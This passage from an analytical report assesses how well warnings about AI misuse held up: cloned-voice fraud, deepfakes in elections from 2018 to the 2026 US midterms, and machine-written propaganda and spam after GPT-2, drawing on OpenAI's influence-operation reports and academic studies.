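The New York Times, Schneier and Saxena had all considered that cloned voices might deceive people who knew the speaker, and Saxena specifically mentioned a parent's voice. Yet the first documented victims were companies, where the employee who answered the telephone also knew the voice and the sums were large enough to justify the effort. Attention then moved to business. Axios described the threat to companies, and Bateman wrote mainly for the financial sector, although he included a scenario about families. He thought cloning a relative's voice took too much research to be worthwhile in grandparent scams aimed at thousands of people, and expected it only in more elaborate versions.

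He has been right in that companies have lost more money, but there may already be more families than companies among the victims of cloned voices. A company that reported an AI-related payment fraud to the FBI in 2025 lost about $224,000 on average, and a family usually has far less to lose. The FBI does not say how many complaints account for the $5 million lost in distress calls, but if the average family lost $10,000, there would have been about 500 such families, compared with 135 companies.

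The same warning is also harder for a family to act on. A company can require a second signature or a return call before anyone sends money, and after one loss it can change the rule for every employee. In the comments under Schneier's post, a reader called Clive Robinson predicted that people would adapt to forged voices as banks had adapted to forged faxes, after one or two frauds. That is a reasonable forecast for institutions, but a grandparent will often be hearing the trick for the first time. People over sixty filed 14% of the AI-related complaints in 2025 and reported 39% of the losses.

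## Deepfakes in elections

Most people who warned about fake politicians were worried about elections, rather than fraud like the imitation of Italy's defence minister. This threat seems to have drawn more warnings than any other misuse of deepfakes. Yet deepfakes hardly featured in the American elections of 2018 and 2020, and they had much less effect on the elections of 2024 than experts had predicted. AI-made material became a regular part of campaign advertising only in the American midterms of November 2026, when campaigns and their allies paid for it openly.

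### Chesney and Citron's scenarios

Two weeks after Reddit closed its deepfake forum, the law professors Chesney and Citron described the political danger in their Lawfare article, *Deepfakes* (2018). They expected people to fake evidence, such as a video of an affair, to hurt personal enemies or to blackmail someone. But most of their examples concerned whole countries. Deepfakes might show officials meeting spies, soldiers murdering civilians, or emergency services announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles. Only one of the nine scenarios on their list mentioned an election. In it, a faked recording "reveals" a candidate's crime on the eve of the vote.

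Chesney and Citron expected foreign intelligence services to try deepfakes, but they thought the technique would spread beyond governments because easy software would let almost anyone use it. They also quoted Farid, who thought that conclusive tests for fakes were decades away. They gave no dates and qualified nearly every scenario with "could" or "might", so no election could have proved them wrong.

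Chesney and Citron's most original idea was that once people know video can be faked, anyone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. In February they described this as a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence, and in a longer article that summer they named it the "liar's dividend". In a passage quoted in the University of Virginia's *Is That Real?*, they wrote that scepticism "can be invoked just as well against authentic as against adulterated content".

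People seem to have dismissed real images and videos as fakes before any of the nine scenarios happened. In June 2019, in the Malaysian case that Deeptrace examined, a minister's allies dismissed an apparently unaltered sex video as a deepfake. Nobody has established who is in the video, so the case is only probable. A clearer example came in August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI, though thousands of people had been there.

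*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) offers some experimental support for the idea that a lying politician could dismiss a genuine video as a deepfake. Americans asked to tell genuine political videos from forged ones often took a genuine video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. But the task itself invited people to look for forgeries, and partisans disbelieved bad news about their own side long before 2017. The experiment shows whom the excuse would work on, but provides little evidence of how much deepfakes have made it more effective.

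### A bet on the 2018 midterms

In June 2018 IEEE Spectrum reported that AI researchers had bet on whether, by the end of the year, someone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that drew more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Climateer Investing reprinted part of the article as *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*. Those involved included the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT initiative on the ethics of AI. The stakes were cocktails. Hwang said the financial interest in faking a president seemed obvious, and asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

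No such video is known to have appeared by the deadline, so those who had bet against it won. InformationWeek's commentary *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*, published after the midterms, found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected them, though it expected worse in future elections.

The bet was small, but of the early political warnings it came closest to a forecast that could be checked. It had a deadline and a number, and people who bet "yes" could lose. The wording also excluded cases that would have made the result unclear, such as a widely seen fake of Barack Obama released that year. Obama was not a candidate, and the video's makers wanted to draw attention to the danger, not to deceive anyone. The terms did not specify who would decide when a video had been debunked.

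### Slingshots in 2020

By October 2020 the expected deepfakes had still not appeared. In an NPR report carried by MPR News (2020), Farid compared the deepfake to a bazooka and simple video editing to a slingshot, and said that "the slingshot works". Someone had slowed footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk. Another popular clip appeared to show Joe Biden wearing a hidden wire on the debate stage, but the "wire" was a crease in his shirt, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021).

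Research by Barari and colleagues suggests why forgers did not bother with anything better. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments they ran in the autumn of 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. In one, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal, presented as a deepfake video, a sound recording, a written story or a sketch by an impersonator. The deepfake was about as credible as the text or the audio. A forger in 2020 would therefore have put a good deal of effort into a deepfake when people were just as ready to believe the same lie in writing. The experiment did not measure how widely each version would have spread, and a video may well attract more people than a written story.

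### The elections of 2023 and 2024

Chesney and Citron's election scenario came true almost exactly in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. It came out during the legally required silence before polling, when the media could say little about it. Šimečka's party finished second, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

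In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its yearly survey of experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. More than half of the world's population lived in places with major elections that year, and newspapers predicted a deluge of deepfakes. The ranking is almost impossible to score for accuracy, because it compares misinformation with risks such as extreme weather and war without naming an event that would show the order to be wrong. It also covers falsehoods made without AI.

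Later that month, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. Chesney and Citron's scenarios did not include a fake politician telling supporters to stay at home. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, later admitted commissioning the call and said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Biden won the primary easily.

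The known cases were small. The robocall reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most, according to a user of *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, a play-money market on Manifold. The market's threshold for a major scandal in the American presidential race was 100,000, and traders at one point put the chance at 26%. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) lists seven countries where people used deepfake videos to influence elections. Its two examples, from Pakistan and Taiwan, each drew hundreds of thousands of views, far more than the robocall reached but well short of the 2 million in the 2018 bet.

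The Pakistani video showed Imran Khan, a former prime minister, giving a victory speech. It was hardly a forgery, since his own party made it because he was in prison and could not record one. The Taiwanese video was a real attempt to deceive, released on election day and showing a former rival endorsing a candidate.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found the same mixture on a larger scale in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They sorted every case in Wired's collection of AI uses in the 2024 elections and judged that half had no deceptive intent. Some were satire, and in others a candidate had used AI openly. Wired's worldwide collection of 78 cannot be complete, because Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues gathered 231 deepfakes from social media around the American election alone for *A Nonpartisan Study of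 Deepfake Activity and Engagement*.

Like Deeptrace's 2019 count, all such collections miss any fake that fooled everyone. That matters less for national politicians than for most victims. A candidate shown taking a bribe in a forged video knows it is false, has strong reason to deny it and can reach the press within the hour. A large, successful forgery therefore seems unlikely to have gone unnoticed, though small ones in private message groups may have.

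### Hwang's forecast, claim by claim

Hwang had returned to his 2018 question in *Deepfakes – Primer and Forecast*, which NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published in May 2020. He concluded that the danger was real but narrower than most people claimed.

He was right about that for at least the next four years. He attributed the scarcity to cost, since training a good model could take several graphics processors at thousands of dollars each, while a misleading caption on an old photograph was free and worked. He expected that to change as the tools became cheaper. A few months later he co-wrote an article headlined "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used as an example of the alarm that had proved unfounded. The headline may overstate what he thought, since editors usually write newspaper headlines.

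His second claim was that mass-market fakes would become less dangerous as they spread. He reasoned that a popular app would leave thousands of examples online, researchers could train detection software on them, and social media companies could then remove the fakes automatically. This has not happened. A month after the forecast, Facebook announced the results of a public contest for deepfake detectors, and the best entry was right only 65% of the time, according to Fortune (2020). Labels attached to the files have not made up for weak detection. According to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* (February 2026), the American standards institute NIST found that watermarks and identifying data often disappear as a file moves between platforms. Hwang knew that detectors did badly on fakes from unfamiliar software, but he thought only sophisticated attackers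 would have such software. The popular programs also kept changing, which he seems not to have allowed for.

He was also wrong that a forger would need a large amount of material on each target, as DeepNude and the voice-cloning programs of 2020 showed. If he had been right, a shortage of footage would have protected candidates in small races, though not presidents, who have been filmed for decades. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat.

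Hwang's last claim was that the main danger came from well-funded campaigns like the Russian operation of 2016, which could build their own models and hold a fake back until a crucial moment. He was right about the timing, as the Slovak recording and the Biden call both appeared two days before a vote and the Taiwanese video appeared on election day. He was mostly wrong about who would make the fakes and how much money they would need. One consultant was behind the Biden call, and according to the journalists' network GIJN, the Financial Times traced the popularity of faked political audio in several countries to cheap programs from start-ups such as ElevenLabs. The makers of the Slovak recording are unknown, so a state may have been involved.

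Hwang's conclusion was more accurate than his reasons for it. Political deepfakes were still scarce in 2024, even though detection had not improved enough to stop mass-market fakes and forgers did not lack material.

### What forgers in Taiwan and India were afraid of

A lack of cheap tools cannot explain the scarcity of election deepfakes either, because many people used such tools to make sexual images and commit fraud. The misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who also judged the alarm about AI and elections to be overstated, attributed much of the scarcity to demand. With a colleague, they had argued in 2023 that people who want misinformation can already find as much as they like, so a larger supply changes little.

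For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) recorded 64 hours of interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, over 55 sessions. They were in Taiwan from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, around the election of 13 January, and interviewed people they call defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. Just after India's national election, they spent most of June 2024 in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai, where they interviewed both defenders and people who made political content, including consultants and influencers. They began with names that experts suggested and asked each interviewee for more. One researcher coded all the interviews by theme.

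Defenders in both places had expected AI to be used mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates. Such attacks were rare, and the interviewees described many other uses. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher said, "Basically everybody thought deepfakes were going to have this scorched earth future," but in India he had mostly seen voter outreach and jokes. Daepp and colleagues sorted the portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering.

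| | Obviously made with AI | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a cloned voice of the candidate singing | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders' faces in a comic Bollywood scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include a controversial remark |

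They use the word deepfake only for hidden, hostile portrayals, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. By that definition, the Slovak recording is a deepfake and Imran Khan's speech is an "auth fake". Other uses showed no politician. Operators reworded one post many times to make it look like the opinion of many people, or adapted videos to the audience's caste and occupation.

Daepp and colleagues found that creators in India avoided hidden attacks mainly because they had something to lose. One influencer had become more careful after an arrest. Balram Vishwakarma, who ran a successful Instagram page and a marketing firm, said nobody would hire him again if he were caught doing something shady. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the founder of an AI company, began putting a visible mark on his work after a fake video of an actress caused a national scandal. Indian fact-checkers noticed that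 people cloned voices with ElevenLabs less after it began charging a dollar a month, because payment tied each user to a bank account. Creators also lost little by being open. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav deliberately made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon, because the people who liked its message did not care whether it was real.

This account explains the contrast with other kinds of misuse better than Hwang's does. Influencers and political parties depend on being known, so they have a reputation to protect. Fraudsters have no such reputation and are already committing a crime, and the operators of undressing apps often work where the law is unclear or unenforced.

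The evidence has limits. People who make political content for a living have a motive to tell researchers that they do it honestly. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and its interviews in India took place after the results, so interviewees were recalling what they had expected. Fact-checkers and governments may have prevented some fakes by preparing for them, as people who defend unfulfilled warnings often argue.

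Daepp and colleagues ended by predicting that persuasive and openly artificial uses would multiply. They thought social pressure and technical measures could together largely keep hidden attacks in check.

### The American midterms of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May 2026, backed by about $20 million in spending. By 4 September it had found 164, backed by just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the group had counted 220 advertisements in 34 states by mid-October. In the whole 2024 campaign it had found less than $50,000 of such spending. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated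 ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million. Republican candidates and groups were responsible for 81% of the advertisements in the October count and about 90% in Deck's.

The Wesleyan researchers found the advertisements through news stories, disclaimers in the advertisements and their own staff, who looked for signs of AI. They stress that these methods miss many. The methods also probably make campaigns look more honest than they were, because advertisements with disclaimers are easier to find. Even so, only 27% of the 220 advertisements from October had a disclaimer.

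The spending figures do not show how much of this advertising was deceptive, because they include any advertisement with AI-made visuals, whether or not it shows someone saying something they never said. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reported that Republicans had used AI to show their opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A party could have done much of this with ordinary photo editing in 2000.

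The best-known deepfake of the campaign came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's official organisation for Senate races. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes the video, which showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading aloud his own social media posts from years earlier. Talarico had written the posts but never made the recording. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner. The video falls between the categories in the table above because it disclosed the use of AI, but in a label that viewers could easily miss.

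Outside advertising, AI was less visible. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected material from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025 and ran it through commercial AI detectors, which flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images. When the researchers tested the image detector on 340 pictures, half of them made with AI, it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 that were not. At that rate, it could flag more than 6.1% of the candidates' images even if none were made with AI, although ordinary campaign photographs may be easier to classify than the test pictures.

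The trend is more reliable, because a constant error rate in the detector would not by itself produce a rise. AI use in congressional and state legislative races rose significantly from 2024 to 2025, and challengers used more of it than incumbents. Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at 505 posts on X with images that the detector had flagged and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform in any of them.

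By 2025, 26 states had passed laws that banned deceptive AI material in elections or required a label on it. Across all offices, Gueorguieva and colleagues found no difference in the amount of AI material used by candidates who were subject to such a law and those who were not. Among candidates for federal office, those subject to a law used slightly less, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show the laws were the cause. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so they would not apply to a campaign's AI-written biography. As of October, there was still no federal rule (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

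Voters dislike the practice more than campaigns seem to fear. In a poll for the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, which Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters called making a video of an opponent saying something they never said unacceptable. The Senate committee released the Talarico video anyway, which is hard to square with Daepp and colleagues' view that a loss of reputation deters people with a name to protect. An American party has less to lose than an Indian influencer, who has to find new clients, because it knows that most of its supporters will vote for it again. Daepp and colleagues also predicted that persuasive uses would multiply, which happened within a year.

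No one knows whether any of this changed an election result. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, lost his 2026 primary after opponents circulated an AI-made video. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum called the video's effect unknowable, and said Trump's endorsement of the other candidate and tens of millions of dollars of outside spending probably mattered more.

### Did the midterms fulfil the warnings?

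Chesney and Citron foresaw the use of deepfakes in elections only in part. They predicted that deepfakes would show politicians in places they had never been, and that the tools would spread far beyond governments. But they expected the makers to be spies, hostile states and anonymous forgers, and they feared a convincing lie that would cause a crisis. In 2026 the typical election deepfake was a familiar kind of attack ad, made by a domestic campaign that bought airtime for it.

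The table measures lead times to two dates. The first is September 2023, when the Slovak recording was released, the earliest well-known case of a faked recording meant to deceive voters just before a national election. The second is October 2026, when Wesleyan's count showed AI-made advertising to be common. For the liar's dividend, the first date is instead June 2019, when the Malaysian video appeared. No survey or official body has shown hidden, hostile fakes to be common in elections, so using the second date for them overstates the evidence.

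| Warning | Harm | Victims | Means | Time | Lead to first case | Lead to AI-made advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron, February 2018: faked politicians | Partly: isolated cases, no crisis | Yes: candidates and voters | Largely: easy tools in many hands | No date | 5 years 7 months | 8 years 8 months |
| Chesney and Citron, February 2018: liar's dividend | Yes, extent unknown | Yes: the public | Yes: no forgery needed | No date | 1 year 4 months | Does not apply |
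| "Yes" camp in the bet, June 2018 | Not by the deadline | Yes: candidates | Not stated | Wrong: end of 2018 | 5 years 3 months | 8 years 4 months |
| Hwang, May 2020 | Largely: limited danger | Partly: only people with much footage | Largely wrong: states and custom-made models | No date, but right about the eve of a vote | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 5 months |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | Too broad to score | None named | Not specified | Two years, but no event to test | None | 2 years 9 months |

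Only the people who bet "yes" had predicted something by a fixed date, and it did not happen by then. The other warnings gave no year. They would look less accurate if they had, since anyone who read them as forecasts for the next election was wrong in 2018 and again in 2020.

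## Machine-written propaganda and spam

Most warnings about deepfakes of politicians came from people who had not helped build the software, but the best-known early warning about machine-written text came from OpenAI, which had just built the model in question. OpenAI later published much of the evidence for judging that warning.

### Withholding GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write a page or more of coherent text, though OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says this took several tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable. Others repeated themselves, changed the subject or described fires burning under water.

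OpenAI named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It therefore withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build their own version, and mainly hoped to gain time for a discussion.

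In May OpenAI moved to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the May version about a quarter. A version half the full size followed in August. OpenAI planned to release the full model a few months later unless its research partners' findings or actual misuse gave it a reason not to.

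OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and listed what it had learned. Cornell University researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size one 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. A centre for the study of extremism had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, it would flag 95 of those and 495 posts by real people.

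OpenAI had so far seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so.

### Was the alarm overdone?

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, summarised the complaints of academic language researchers, most of whom thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract the press. The thread *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, on the forum of fast.ai, the teaching group that published Howard's post, drew similar replies. One poster pointed out that people keep driving even though cars can run people over.

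The online magazine The Gradient published both sides. *OpenAI* appealed to the company to release the model. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, answered the comparison with Photoshop, which had not ruined public life, by arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media to learn what was true.

The critics were right about GPT-2 itself but wrong that it was nothing special, since the models behind the cases below are its direct successors. Nobody can tell whether the staged release prevented misuse or there was none to prevent, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months.

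In October 2019, before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a Harvard student used the model in a study to write public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which covers health care for people on low incomes. The student submitted the comments as if they came from ordinary citizens, and volunteers could not tell them from real ones. The study required only one student and a version of the model that OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish.

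### What Goldstein and colleagues expected

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) use the Idaho case as one of their examples in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. The report came from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research centre, and grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway a particular audience's opinions. Goldstein and colleagues asked how language models would change who runs such operations, how they run them and what they publish.

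Their argument includes a calculation in which *w* is a propagandist's hourly wage, *H* is the number of posts that person can write per hour, *R* is the number of machine-written drafts they can check per hour, and *p* is the share of drafts good enough to use. A post written by hand costs *w/H*. To get one usable machine-written post, somebody has to check 1/*p* drafts on average, which costs *w/(pR)*. If running the model costs almost nothing, the machine-written post is cheaper whenever *R/H* is greater than 1/*p*.

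At $20 an hour, a person who writes ten posts an hour produces them for $2 each. If the same person can check 100 drafts an hour and only a fifth are usable, each post costs $1. Models have improved so much since 2022 that the usable share, *p*, must now be far higher, which increases the saving. But the formula covers only the writing. Goldstein and colleagues listed distribution as a separate need for propagandists, and cheaper writing does not make distribution easier.

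They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but much less sure how. They described their account of future developments as "not intended as explicit forecasts", and it gave no dates and few numbers. Their table of likely changes can still be checked, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned.

### Influence operations from 2024 to 2026

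The first of those reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), describes five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial company in Israel. All five used OpenAI's models to write more text, with fewer language mistakes, than their staff could have written alone. None relied only on AI. Some generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular, and some published the model's refusals by mistake.

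OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None of the five scored above 2, meaning they posted on several platforms but did not reach real communities. Most later operations did little better. The main X account of Stop News, a Russian campaign, had 172 followers when OpenAI (2025) looked at the campaign again. In June 2026, according to PC Gamer, OpenAI put a Chinese campaign against American data centres in the lowest category. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports a rating at the lower end of 3 for a Russian campaign that August.

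The exception was a Russian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which also covers an Iranian one. The Russian operation ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, chiefly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5, higher than any it had disrupted before.

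AI seems to have had little to do with that score. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced most of the centre's material. Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to remove the need to hire real people, a risky step that had exposed an earlier Russian operation, but the most successful operation on OpenAI's list was still hiring them in 2026.

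The operators took credit for a forged email that instructed schools in Lima to hold events mentioning Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Newspapers in Peru and Poland carried the story. OpenAI warned that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian operation is a more useful comparison because the same people used ChatGPT for two kinds of writing. They invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, and found that the comments drew few likes, views or replies. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, whereas the operators posted the comments only from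 their own accounts. The operators also put more work into the articles, so audience size may not explain the whole difference in ratings.

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought much of the difference came from the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

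### Scoring the expected changes

| Change expected in 2023 | Evidence by October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, and more varied ones | OpenAI had exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, but nobody has a comparable earlier count | Unclear |
| Firms for hire become more important | An Israeli company in 2024; the Iranian articles also looked like paid work | Probably right |
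| Campaigns grow in scale | More text, in more languages | Right about output |
| Existing methods become cheaper | Translation, proofreading, debugging and internal reports | Right |
| New methods appear, such as one-to-one chatbots | A chatbot in a romance scam; little sign of them in propaganda | Right mainly about fraud |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | Fewer mistakes, and editors accepted the articles; no measured effect on opinion | Half right |
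| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | The Iranian articles ran for 15 months, but other operators gave themselves away | Cannot be judged |

The claim in the last row can't be settled because undiscovered operations aren't counted, and neither are the most successful deepfakes. Using a commercial chatbot also makes some propagandists easier to catch, since the company can read what they typed.

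OpenAI helped to write the forecast, sells the product and supplies most of the evidence, so its reports call for some caution. It has an interest in showing both that it catches abusers and that they achieve little. It also sees only what happens on its own service. The February report describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a planned campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers, which OpenAI cannot monitor.

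Some outside evidence comes from *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026), which examined 17.5 million comments on the Facebook and Instagram pages of European public broadcasters and found coordinated political campaigns, hate speech and commercial spam. The study does not show how much of this material language models wrote, and networks of fake commenters existed long before GPT-2.

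American political work may belong in the table too. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) describes how an advocacy group received a request for comment from a "reporter" that turned out to be a bot. Tyler Johnston, who wrote the article, found links between the news site and Targeted Victory, a firm involved in political spending on behalf of OpenAI's interests. According to the headline, OpenAI's political fund only "appears" to be paying for the site. If Johnston is right, OpenAI's reports on foreign propagandists leave out an American case connected to the company's own interests.

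### Spam and fraud

OpenAI's warning about spam came true before its warning about propaganda. In July 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described 1,140 automated Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote dubious cryptocurrency sites. They found the network because some of the accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusal messages.

By 2026 the methods were more elaborate. OpenAI's February report describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used social media advertisements to target Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Workers using ChatGPT then took over on Telegram and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify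 these figures.

In a second scam, criminals posed as law firms that recover stolen money and as the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. All four uses that OpenAI named in 2019 had therefore happened, but by 2026 existing criminal businesses were often using the model for translation, which was not on the 2019 list.

### The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic

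The most quoted forecast of how much content machines would produce came from the European police agency Europol. In an April 2022 report on deepfakes, it wrote that experts expected as much as 90% of online content to be synthetic by 2026. The figure appears to go back to *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the political consultant Nina Schick. In it Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, which sells AI-made video, suggested that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video within three to five years. His guess about video seems to have become an expert estimate about all online content by the time it appeared in Europol's report.

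The forecast gives a number and a date, but it is hard to check because "online content" could mean everything on the internet or only what is new, and "synthetic" could include an article whose author used AI to fix the grammar. Two marketing companies made the best-known counts for text, and the results depend heavily on the definition. Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive through a detector and found that by late 2024 about half of new articles were mostly AI-written, and that the share had then stopped rising. Ahrefs examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found that about 74% contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written.

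Both counts depend on detectors that make mistakes, and neither covers 2026 or video. They are still far from 90%, except perhaps if any trace of AI counts, and by that measure the forecast could yet prove roughly right. Graphite also found that people wrote about 86% of the articles in Google's search results, so machine-written articles may be half of what is published but only a small part of what people read.

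### Cheap volume and mass persuasion

Most of the evidence that machines can persuade comes from experiments. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study in which propaganda articles by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. In another study, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails as often as the students' on some topics and slightly less often on others. This shows that the emails could pass as human, but not that they could change a legislator's mind.

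Stronger evidence came in 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to chatbots about political issues. The conversations shifted opinions more than a short written message did. The most persuasive chatbots also made more false statements.

These results are important, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation. A propagandist first has to find people willing to talk to a stranger about politics, and the Iranian comments got almost no replies. The romance scammers found their targets by paying for advertisements and offering something people wanted. A campaign that did the same for a political cause, or one run through a chatbot that people already use every day, might come much closer to the experimental results.

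Open propaganda may already work better than covert propaganda. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard*, Jessica Brandt, who used to lead the American intelligence community's work on foreign influence, judges Iran's memes and AI videos about the 2026 war nimble and culturally resonant. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement of changed opinions, and much of the appeal lies in jokes that a witty diplomat could have written without AI.

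The table measures lead times to May 2024, when OpenAI described the first influence operations it had caught, and to October 2026, when its list had reached 30 operations. The second date stands in for the point when such operations became widespread, because no official body counts them.

| Warning | Harm | Victims | Means | Time | Lead to first case | Lead to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
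| OpenAI, February 2019 | Yes: all four uses | Hardly named | Largely: cheap text, but from later models | No date | 5 years 3 months | 7 years 8 months |
| Europol, April 2022 | Volume only | None named | Not stated | 2026: probably wrong | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Goldstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Largely: more output, persuasion unproven | Partly: audiences in general | Largely: but hired people still mattered | No date | 1 year 4 months | 3 years 9 months |

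For spam alone, the time between the warning and the first case falls to about four and a half years for OpenAI and six months for Goldstein and colleagues. Neither warning identified the people who would lose money, and police in Jakarta would have found no mention of lonely men or yacht advertisements in either.

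## Expert panels that forecast many harms at once

Each of the warnings described above dealt with one technique or one kind of harm. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of experts tried to survey everything that criminals, spies and governments might do with AI. Their forecasts were best on fraud. None gave much thought to fake sexual images of private people, although face-swapped pornography had appeared before any of the groups published.

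### Twenty-six authors and a five-year horizon

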